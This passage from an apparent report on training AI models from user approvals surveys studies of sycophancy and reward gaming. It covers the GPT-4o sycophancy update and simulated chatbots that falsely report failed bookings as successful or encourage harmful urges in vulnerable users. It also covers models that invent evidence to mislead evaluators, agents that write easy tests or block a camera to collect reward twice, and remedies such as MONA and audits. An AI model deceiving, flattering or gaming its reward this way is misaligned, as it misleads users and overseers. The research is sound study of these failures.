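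Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, express the third premise as a formula. They study an idealised form of RLHF, which multiplies each output's initial probability by exp(β*r*) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here *r* is the reward and β is how hard the training pushes for it. If a share *p* of the initial outputs has some flaw, training changes that share by

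*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*,

where *m*₁ is the average of exp(β*r*) over flawed outputs, *m*₀ the average over the others and *Z* the average over all of them. The flaw spreads whenever *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀.

Suppose 20% of answers are flawed, flawed answers score 1, sound ones score 0.5, and β is 2. Training then doubles the flawed share to 40%. If 1% of answers had been flawed at first, the share would rise to only 2.7%, so light training does fairly little harm to a model that almost never makes mistakes.

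More training can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose sound answers still earn 0.5, but one flawed answer in ten is so impressive that it earns 3, while the others earn 0, so flawed answers average 0.3. With β at 0.1, the share of flawed answers falls slightly, from 20% to 19.8%. With β at 2, it rises to 79%, because strong training makes the model favor the few answers with the highest rewards. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would miss this increase.

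### Three ways to raise an approval rate

A model can raise its approval rate by doing better work, by presenting the same work more persuasively, or by avoiding proposals that users would question. Suppose a coding assistant makes 200 proposals, 120 of them correct, and users approve 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The table shows three changes that would each raise the approval rate from 66% to 75%.

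| What changes | Proposals made | Correct proposals | Wrong proposals approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 120 | 24 of 80 | 66% |
| The work improves | 200 | 150 | 15 of 50 | 75% |
| Wrong proposals become more convincing | 200 | 120 | 42 of 80 | 75% |
| The assistant avoids proposals that users might question | 120 | 90 | 9 of 30 | 75% |

The developer can't distinguish between these cases using the approval rate alone. They also need an independent check of correctness and a count of the proposals that the assistant no longer makes. Composer's avoidance of risky edits is an example of the case in the last row.

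### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest example from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

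OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

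An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately could have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher overall until ratings make up about 29% of the reward. If three changes each shift 10% of the total weight from the primary signal to ratings, the candid answer stays ahead after any two of them, but the flattering one wins after all three.

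OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Because this was partly the same kind of signal that had just trained the model, the tests were a poor way to detect whether it had learned to win ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy and had no pre-release test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

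The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy and try releasing some models to volunteers first.

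The episode doesn't prove that thumbs ratings alone caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no test of the same update without the ratings. Memory may have contributed too, although OpenAI had no evidence that it increases sycophancy in general. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without further training.

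### Failed bookings and simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already reported more extreme behaviour in simulation. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot with repeated rounds of KTO, which learns from unpaired thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, and each round used new conversations with the latest version of the chatbot.

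In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users saw the chatbot's messages but not the tool's response, and they tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it carried on as if it hadn't tried to book yet, or asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

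The false confirmation is an example of persuasive presentation, and the remark about the weather is avoidance. The chatbot couldn't do the task any better because the tool didn't work. The best answer it could give was an honest report of the error, but users rated that badly. Any real product could create the same incentive if it sometimes can't do a task.

In another setting, users told the chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. A model's output depends on its context, and the users' backgrounds differed, so negative ratings from the majority did little to discourage harmful answers to the minority. In the main experiment, the backgrounds of the 2% described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result didn't depend on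 that description.

Behaviour aimed at so few people is hard to find. If the chatbot behaved badly in every conversation with the 2% and in no others, a developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change, even when every user in training rewarded harmful answers.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first, mixing in standard safety data, improved the model's scores on the public tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when that data was as much as 75% of the training mix. The second used a separate model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot tried to talk users out of booking instead of lying that bookings had succeeded. In some other settings, the chatbot still learned harmful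 behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

These experiments show that the behaviour can arise, but not how often it would with real users. The team chose settings where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that one of the four was unrealistic. The result for the 2% assumes that some people reward harmful encouragement, which seems plausible. The booking result needs a weaker assumption, since even a sensible user might thank an assistant for a booking she believes it made.

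In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in shopping assistants. Each assistant could see some or all of a product's features, while the shopper could see only its price. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model claimed that a product had the feature the shopper wanted, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
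|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The test used equal numbers of the three cases, so the assistant's information supported about 73% of its positive claims before training and only 39% after. Its claims had come to depend less on what it had been told. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers and concluded that it hadn't become much more confused about the products.

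### Human evaluators misled after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make a model's mistakes more convincing to people. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The first model's reward came from either a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments or a general one trained on votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The second model was rewarded when its programs passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

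The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with 3 minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with 10 minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. Training barely changed how often the models were right.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
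| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read and passed evaluators' tests more often. Evaluators spent slightly longer on them than on programs from the untrained model, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

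Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind this study. The training code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the passage. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't determine whether its answer was correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

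Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed close to 50%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, and Carroll co-led the booking study. But they object that the original experiment doesn't represent ordinary RLHF.

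This criticism greatly weakens the case that standard training on human judgements makes models misleading. But the question-answering experiment still shows what can happen when a model can't find the truth and its reward can't detect errors. Training made the model's arguments more persuasive, even to people who had the passage in front of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and people had three minutes, so they couldn't have read everything. Many people approve long code changes under similar conditions.

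The result for programs is less certain. The experiment's code had shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which could have encouraged dense code. However, nobody has shown that fixing this would remove the effect. A developer who runs two quick tests before pressing Accept also gives much the same reward as the experiment did.

### How much sycophancy comes from approval?

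Recent studies of models whose developers published intermediate versions suggest that much sycophancy appears before training on human preferences, the stage researchers often blame for it.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest increases came from a later stage that used automatically checked rewards and no human judgements.

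However, other models had written much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training, so human approval could have influenced the results indirectly. Yang and colleagues also found that in all three models' preference data, the preferred answers were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity. Even so, the preference data often had little effect on these models.

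The origin also depends on the kind of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. When a prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models that had only been pretrained moved towards that answer, and they moved further if the claim came from a professor. But when a user objected to an answer the model had already given, without offering a reason or an alternative, the pretrained models mostly kept it. Every version with further training gave way more often, including two that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. This habit can therefore also begin before preference training.

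People's preference for agreeable answers also varies between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed three datasets in which people chose between answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study people's differing values. Much of this agreement was appropriate because the user had said something true.

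The datasets differed more when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. For these claims, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred answers that agreed less. Shapira and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena encourages sycophancy because its users vote on answers to their own prompts, and someone who writes a mistaken prompt may also prefer an answer that repeats the mistake. The figures fit this explanation, but the datasets differ in many other ways. If it is correct, approval interfaces are especially likely to encourage sycophancy, because the person who approves a proposal is usually the one who asked for it.

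Training on preferences can also reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score answers to questions that contained a user's mistaken belief. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than those that didn't. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. A model could therefore become less sycophantic on average while becoming more sycophantic on a large minority of questions.

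They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to keep the share of such answers from rising. In the earlier example, where flawed answers earned 1 and sound ones 0.5, it would be 0.5. But the training system must know which beliefs are false to apply the penalty, and users' approvals don't provide that information.

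### Do real users catch what benchmarks miss?

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are more optimistic about learning from live users. They accept that a complete product gives a model more ways to exploit its reward than a simulation does. But because they expect real users to be stricter than a benchmark, they see each attempted exploit as a bug report that helps the team improve its training system. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

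Cursor's experience gives this argument some support, since the team found and fixed both exploits it has described. But broken tool calls and a falling number of edits leave clear traces in the company's data. If a fault leaves no such trace and users can't see it, nobody files a bug report. A company can also only publish the exploits it has found.

The strength of the argument depends on when people notice a fault. A programmer may see a crash within minutes, find the date bug only when someone enters a birthday in 1965, and never discover a security hole. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, a fault that goes unnoticed for 30 days could persist through as many as 144 updates, each of which may have reinforced it.

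Training could also turn visible faults into hidden ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 code changes crash when the user tries them. The model could learn to fix the cause, or to suppress the error and let the program continue with missing data. If users check only whether the program runs, both approaches would raise approval equally. Which one the model learns would then depend largely on which it already tends to produce.

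A demanding user who can't verify an assistant's claims may encourage more fabrication than an easygoing one. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded models only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. After 100 training steps, models trained on neutral listeners used false information at a rate of 0.73, while the rate for models trained on stubborn listeners was nearly 1. In one set of games with stubborn listeners, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

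Cursor's argument is convincing for faults that users notice quickly, because a live product includes reactions that a benchmark doesn't. It is much weaker for faults like the failed booking, where users responded positively because they couldn't see what had gone wrong.

### Approving a plan before seeing the result

Some researchers see approval as a safer training target than results, if the person giving it is careful and thinks ahead. In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which would choose the actions that an overseer would rate most highly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a related idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

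Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximise its immediate reward plus the rewards expected later. MONA trains each action to maximise only

*rᴵ* + *rᴬ*,

where *rᴵ* is the immediate reward and *rᴬ* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer considers useful.

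Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks only whether the tests are correct, so easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9. The program then earns 1.0 if the tests are easy and 0.5 if they are thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests (1.9) over thorough ones (1.4). MONA gives the test-writing step 0.9 in both cases, so the agent has no incentive to write easy tests to raise its later reward.

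Farquhar and colleagues ran an experiment much like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but overly simple tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It got a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewrite to decide whether to approve the loan. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. In the data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and more doubtfully for an English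 one. Changing the stated nationality sharply reduced this model's reward but did not affect the reward of the model trained with MONA.

The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that took enough future steps into account blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

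The method failed when approval depended on results. In a version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model completed each task, and the outcome determined the approval for the first step. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone. The overseer therefore has to base approval on whether a step seems sensible, without using information about how it turned out.

Like MONA, permission prompts and plan reviews ask for a judgement before the agent acts. MONA could also remove an incentive created by approval fatigue. If reviewers become less careful as a session goes on and training rewards the whole session, an agent could benefit from asking for many trivial permissions before a risky one. With MONA, the later approval would not add to the reward for the early requests. This is an inference that none of the experiments described here tested.

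MONA doesn't solve the problem of a single misleading proposal. Farquhar and colleagues note that it can't prevent sycophancy, because one flattering answer can win approval immediately, and that agents still have an incentive to manipulate whoever gives approval. They also expect it to reduce performance somewhat, because the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. They don't recommend MONA for current systems.

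The case for MONA also assumes an overseer who thinks carefully about each step. Claude Code's testers, who stopped fewer than one in six dangerous commands, didn't meet that standard. Delayed feedback lets people judge an action once they know its result. This could expose the failed booking, but it would bring back the dependence on results that MONA is designed to avoid.

### Would edits or reasons narrow the gap?

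Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators only whether an output was correct, and they leave open whether more detailed feedback would be harder to exploit. None of the studies described here trained the same model on approvals, edits and reasons and then compared the approval gaps, so any answer must rely on indirect evidence.

A reward model can misjudge what a reviewer would say, and the reviewer can misjudge the output. Edits and reasons should reduce the first kind of error, because they give the training system more information about the reviewer's opinion. Consistent with this, Ye and Benton's experiment with short stories found that a reward model trained on written reviews was much harder to exploit than one trained only on scores. But they measured quality by the reviewer's own scores, so they couldn't detect the reviewer's mistakes.

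Editing also helps with the second kind of error when it makes people read more closely. Ana might approve a flattering email at a glance but cut the flattery if she had to revise it before sending it to Sam. But if she reads the false sentence "Your flight is booked" and believes it, she has no reason to change it, and imitation would reinforce it like any other flaw she left in.

Asking people for edits can make them miss more errors. Beck and colleagues found that people let more wrong figures through when they had to correct the ones they flagged.

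Reasons for approving might be more useful than reasons for rejecting, because the faults that users miss are in the work they approve. If Ana approves a booking and writes "I got the airline's confirmation", the developer knows that she checked something other than the assistant's message. If she writes "It says it's booked", the developer has no evidence that she did. A training system could give the first kind of approval more weight, although people who had to explain every approval might soon start typing whatever let them continue.

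## How can an approval interface be designed and tested for training?

Once a developer trains on approvals, the approval screen is used to measure the quality of the model's proposals as well as to control its actions. Approvals may reflect something other than quality, such as how rushed the user was, and some important cases produce no measurement at all. Several changes to the screen and the log could help, but most require more effort from users, which is a risk because tired users give worse answers.

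| Change | Error it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate controls for permission and quality | The log records permission as praise | A second question, which many users will skip | Indirect, from experiments on layout and wording |
| "Not reviewed" and "can't tell" buttons | The log records guesses and unread approvals as opinions | Fewer labels, and an easy way to avoid a hard judgement | Survey research on "don't know" options |
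| Cheap local edits | Users leave small flaws in because fixing them takes too long | Engineering work | Inference from how people weigh effort |
| Fuller logging | Nobody can tell later what a click meant | Privacy and storage | Experience with other systems that learn from use |
| Leaving some approvals out of training | Careless and automatic approvals count as good examples | Less data, and new gaps that a model can exploit | Simulations, and Composer's discarded tool calls |

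### What users can answer

An agent could ask for permission with the options Run and Don't Run, and ask about quality in a separate question, such as "Was this a useful step?" The second question could appear after the command finishes, when the user can see what it did. If it appeared after a random 2% of commands, someone who answers 100 permission prompts a day would see it about twice. The training system would treat those two answers as judgements of quality, and use the 100 permission answers only to learn what this user allows.

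Nobody appears to have tested this split. In the study of tweet labelling, people used each label least when both were on one screen, which is some reason to keep the questions apart. Rewording a single button may not be enough, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted people's answers only a little. A developer could test a new wording by including a few proposals whose quality she already knows.

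A "not reviewed" button would let users separate the approvals they gave without reading from the rest. Suppose users read 60 of every 100 proposals they approve, and 5% of those 60 are bad. They approve the other 40 unread, and 20% of those are bad, so 11 of the 100 are bad. If users marked all 40 as "not reviewed", 3 of the remaining 60 approvals would be bad, or 5%. If they marked only 20 of the 40, 7 of the remaining 80 would be bad, or about 9%. Users whose employers can see the log would have a good reason not to press the button.

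The "Can't tell" option is for someone who has read the proposal but lacks the knowledge or time to judge it. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. Without that option, people with no opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The remaining answers aren't necessarily more accurate when the option is added, because some people with useful opinions may also choose "I don't know" as the easier response.

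The developer still has to decide how training should treat these responses. If "can't tell" counts as a rejection, the model will learn to avoid work that is hard to check, even when the work is good. If the training system discards these responses, the model can escape a negative reward by making proposals that are hard to check, much as Composer escaped one by making broken tool calls. Sending a random sample of these proposals to experts would avoid both problems, but would take up the experts' time.

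Repeating questions can show how much people's readings vary. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking some people about the same item at different times, in different words or in a different order. They recommend excluding or down-weighting answers that seem to reflect no opinion, and rewriting the question when answers depend on its wording. They accept that checking everything would cost too much, and they don't know how small a sample would be enough. These checks miss people who consistently misread the question. If Ana always takes "good email" to mean "polite email", her answers will be stable but will be a poor measure of accuracy. The developer would have to ask her what she meant.

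Easy edits include typing directly into a draft and accepting or rejecting a code change line by line. In the date example, a line-by-line control would have let the developer keep five lines and reject the faulty one, so the log would hold six labels instead of one wrong label for the whole change. Editing should stay optional, because people let more wrong emissions figures through when they had to correct the ones they flagged.

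### What to log and what to leave out

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) identifies incorrect data collection as a recurring fault in systems that learn from their own decisions. The paper's Decision Service tries out alternatives, logs what happened, learns from the log and deploys the result. The exploring and logging steps are meant to make the data unbiased before learning starts.

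For an approval screen, a useful record would contain:

- the exact text on the screen, and any part that the user had to scroll or click to see
- how long the proposal was visible, and whether its window was active
- which button was the default, and whether a person or a saved rule answered
- the versions of the model and the interface, and how many prompts the user had already answered in the session
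- the chance that the system would show this proposal or select it for review.

The editor should save these details at the moment of the decision, because a developer can't reliably work out a month later which button was the default. Time on screen doesn't reliably show how carefully someone reviewed a proposal. A user may have left it open while she made coffee, and the developer with the date bug approved after four seconds because she planned to run the tests. A log this detailed also records someone's working day closely, so a company might collect the full version only from users who agree to it.

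With these details, a developer can leave the least trustworthy approvals out of training. Automatic accepts are the clearest candidates. Other exclusions can backfire if the model can influence what gets excluded. For example, a company might drop every response after the fiftieth prompt in a session because of approval fatigue. An agent trained on whole sessions could then benefit from asking 50 trivial questions first, since its later failures would not count against it. Excluding whole types of task in advance is safer. The exclusion should cover rejections as well as approvals. If the company dropped only the approvals of database changes, the agent would learn from the remaining rejections never to propose one.

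A company can also permanently exclude a random group of users from training and use their responses as a test. This would show whether the model has learned the habits of particular users, but it would miss flaws that users in both groups overlook.

### Feedback after the outcome

Some flaws become visible only later, so a developer can also look at what happened to work after it was approved. Cursor, for example, measures whether its agent's edits persist. A company that drafts clinical notes could check whether a doctor amended a note the following week, and a travel company could check whether a booking exists.

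Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why this could change what a model learns. Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to predict how it will turn out. If *U*(*s*) is the value to her of a situation *s*, her immediate rating reflects

E[*U*(*s*)], with *s* drawn from her beliefs.

The assistant's words shape those beliefs, so it can earn a better rating by making her too optimistic. If she rates the advice after seeing the outcome, the rating reflects

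E[*U*(*s*)], with *s* drawn from what actually happens.

False optimism then no longer helps the assistant.

Real outcomes can be slow or harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. A user chooses a product on the assistant's advice, and a language model generates the outcome (for instance, the television turns out not to be 8K). The user rates the assistant only after seeing this outcome. The simulation may contain errors, but the assistant's words don't affect them, so the assistant has no incentive to exploit them.

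In the main experiments, the assistant knew the features of three products, and the user had to ask about the one feature she needed. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the user, simulated the outcomes, and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training smaller Llama models. The researchers scored each purchase as −1 if the product lacked the needed feature, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the average score to below zero, while training on ratings given in hindsight raised both.

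The team then tested two of the trained models with 200 people, 100 per model, across ten shopping scenarios. Participants first rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| Average result | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
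| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the models. The experiment is good evidence that the timing of a question affects what a model learns, and people confirmed the result even though the training data came from simulated users. But the setting was favourable, because the outcome was a single fact that arrived within minutes and settled whether the advice had been good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need a more elaborate simulation.

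Real outcomes take longer to arrive. If the model is updated every five hours, a result that takes a week arrives more than 30 versions late. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older version's data is harder and makes a behaviour more likely to go past the point where it helps.

Outcomes also depend on more than the quality of an edit. A company may remove good code because it cancelled a feature, or keep bad code because nobody reads it. Suppose good edits survive 80% of the time and bad ones 60%. If one model's edits are good 90% of the time and another's 85%, their survival rates will be 78% and 77%. The five-point difference in quality becomes a one-point difference in survival, and detecting it takes about 40 times as many edits as it would if experts could judge each edit perfectly.

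Outcomes are therefore probably more useful for comparing models than for training on individual proposals. If the developer assigns users to models at random, cancelled features and unread files should affect both about equally, and a large enough sample will reveal the difference between the models.

### Correcting for missing reviews

Companies will usually have outcomes or expert reviews for only some proposals, and often for an unrepresentative selection. If they know each proposal's chance of selection, they can correct for it. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, apply the standard method, inverse-probability weighting, to film ratings. To estimate the average of some quantity *y* over *N* proposals, they would calculate

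(1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*/*pᵢ*,

where the sum covers only the reviewed proposals and *pᵢ* is the chance of reviewing proposal *i*. A proposal with a 10% chance of review therefore stands for ten like it. The table applies this to a company that reviews risky proposals more often than routine ones, with *y* = 1 for a bad proposal and 0 for a good one.

| | Routine | Risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
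| Bad proposals | 360 | 300 | 660 |
| Chance of review | 10% | 50% | |
| Reviewed proposals | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Bad proposals found | 36 | 150 | 186 |
| Weight (1/*p*) | 10 | 2 | |
| Weighted number of bad proposals | 360 | 300 | 660 |

Without weights, the company would conclude that 186 of 1,400 proposals, or 13.3%, are bad. The weighted estimate is 660 of 10,000, or 6.6%, which is correct. In training, the developer can multiply each record's loss by that record's weight. If a proposal must first appear on the screen and then be selected for review, *p* is the product of the two chances.

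The method requires every proposal to have some chance of review. If a saved rule approves all routine proposals and nobody checks them, *p* is 0 and there are no records to weight. The company would find only the 300 risky cases and estimate that 3% of proposals are bad. Autocomplete has the same problem if it always hides suggestions below a threshold. Showing a few of them at random would fix this, though users would see some poor suggestions. For dangerous commands, a reviewer could judge a random sample without running them.

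Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew every rating but revealed only about 5%. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first set of predictions and 0.026 for the second. Unweighted estimates from the visible ratings were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first set look better even though it was worse. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

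Weighting makes estimates less stable when some proposals have a very small chance of review. A reviewed bad proposal that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of review counts as 1,000 bad proposals. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of *N* often reduces this variation and adds only a small bias. Capping the weights is another option. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) mentions it among other remedies and notes that weighting depends heavily on accurate probabilities.

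A company knows each case's probability of being rated if it selects the cases itself, but has to estimate it if users decide when to respond. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) shows how this can fail in a simulation of thumbs ratings on about 10,000 chatbot answers, 62.5% of which were good. When only the topic affected whether users responded, weighting the ratings to correct for each topic's response rate gave an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the truth. When dissatisfied users were also up to ten times as likely to respond, the raw ratings suggested that 26% of answers were good, and weighting raised this only to 38%. Every rating within a topic gets the same weight, so dissatisfied users remain over-represented.

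Morandi and Viswanathan got a better estimate by adding assumptions about how users respond, such as that around 7% of satisfied users leave a rating. Their estimate rose to 55%, with a plausible range of 38% to 72%. But 7% was also the average in their simulation. A real company can't read this rate directly from its log, because the log shows thumbs-up ratings but not how many satisfied users left no rating.

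Silence causes a similar problem in training. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies signals such as copying an answer. A user copies an answer only if she likes it and has a reason to copy it. A 20% copy rate could mean that 40% of users liked the answer and half of those copied it, or that 80% liked it and a quarter of those copied it. In simulations on three datasets, plain inverse-probability weighting made a reward model worse on one, barely changed it on another and improved it slightly on the third. A method that estimated liking and copying separately explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 12%, 15% and 55% when silence counted as dislike. It also produced safer chatbots after reinforcement learning.

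The guarantee holds only if the method separates the two causes correctly and every copy means the user liked the answer. The equivalent assumption about approvals would often be false. Reviewing a random sample is less elegant than either model but needs fewer assumptions.

### An experiment that would answer the main question

None of these corrections shows whether edits or reasons would produce a better model than approvals and rejections alone. A company could find out by randomly assigning users to three interfaces for a few weeks. One group could only approve or reject, the second could also edit, and the third could also give a reason. All three groups would see proposals from the same model. The company would then train a separate copy of that model on each group's data and test the three copies on new tasks.

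Several details would affect whether the result means anything:

- **Teams.** Colleagues share saved rules and review one another's work, so the company should assign whole teams to an interface.
- **Amount of data.** A user can make 900 four-second clicks in an hour, or write 36 reasons that take 100 seconds each. The company could compare the models after equal numbers of proposals and again after equal amounts of user time.
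- **Missing answers.** People who ignore the comment box should stay in the reason group. Otherwise the experiment would compare the most talkative users with everyone else.
- **Luck in training.** Two training runs on the same data can give different models, so the company should repeat each group's training several times.

To help explain the result, the company could train a second model on the edit group's log, using only whether users approved and not what they changed. If this model also beats the one from the approve-or-reject group, having an edit box probably made people approve more carefully. If only the model trained on the edits does, the benefit comes from the edited text.

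Experts would judge the outputs in random order, without knowing which model produced each one, and would have enough time and information to check them. A new group of users would approve or reject the same outputs, all using the same interface. Each model's overall approval gap would be the difference between the users' and experts' approval rates. The company could then release each model to a randomly chosen group of users and compare rewrites, defects and complaints after a month or more.

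The company should also decide in advance which results would block a launch, much as OpenAI promised to do after its sycophantic update. It would also be worthwhile to run at least one more round, with each group using its own model, because small differences in approval can grow over repeated training.

### How large should an audit be?

An audit would have experts check a random sample of the proposals that users approved. If the shares of bad approvals in two groups are *a* and *b*, and the experts check *n* cases per group, the standard error of the difference is

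√[(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))/*n*].

Suppose an audit finds shares of 12% and 8%. With 400 cases per group, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 percentage points, so the four-point difference is about 1.9 standard errors, just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The last column of the table shows how often an audit would reach that threshold if the true shares were 12% and 8%.

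| Cases per group | Difference in standard errors | 95% interval for the difference | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.3 | −1.9 to 9.9 points | 27% |
| 400 | 1.9 | −0.1 to 8.1 points | 47% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.4 to 6.6 points | 85% |
| 2,000 | 4.2 | 2.1 to 5.9 points | 99% |

With 400 cases per group, the company would detect a real four-point difference slightly less than half the time. With 1,000, it would usually detect the difference. If each case takes an expert ten minutes, auditing 1,000 from each of the three interfaces would take 500 hours.

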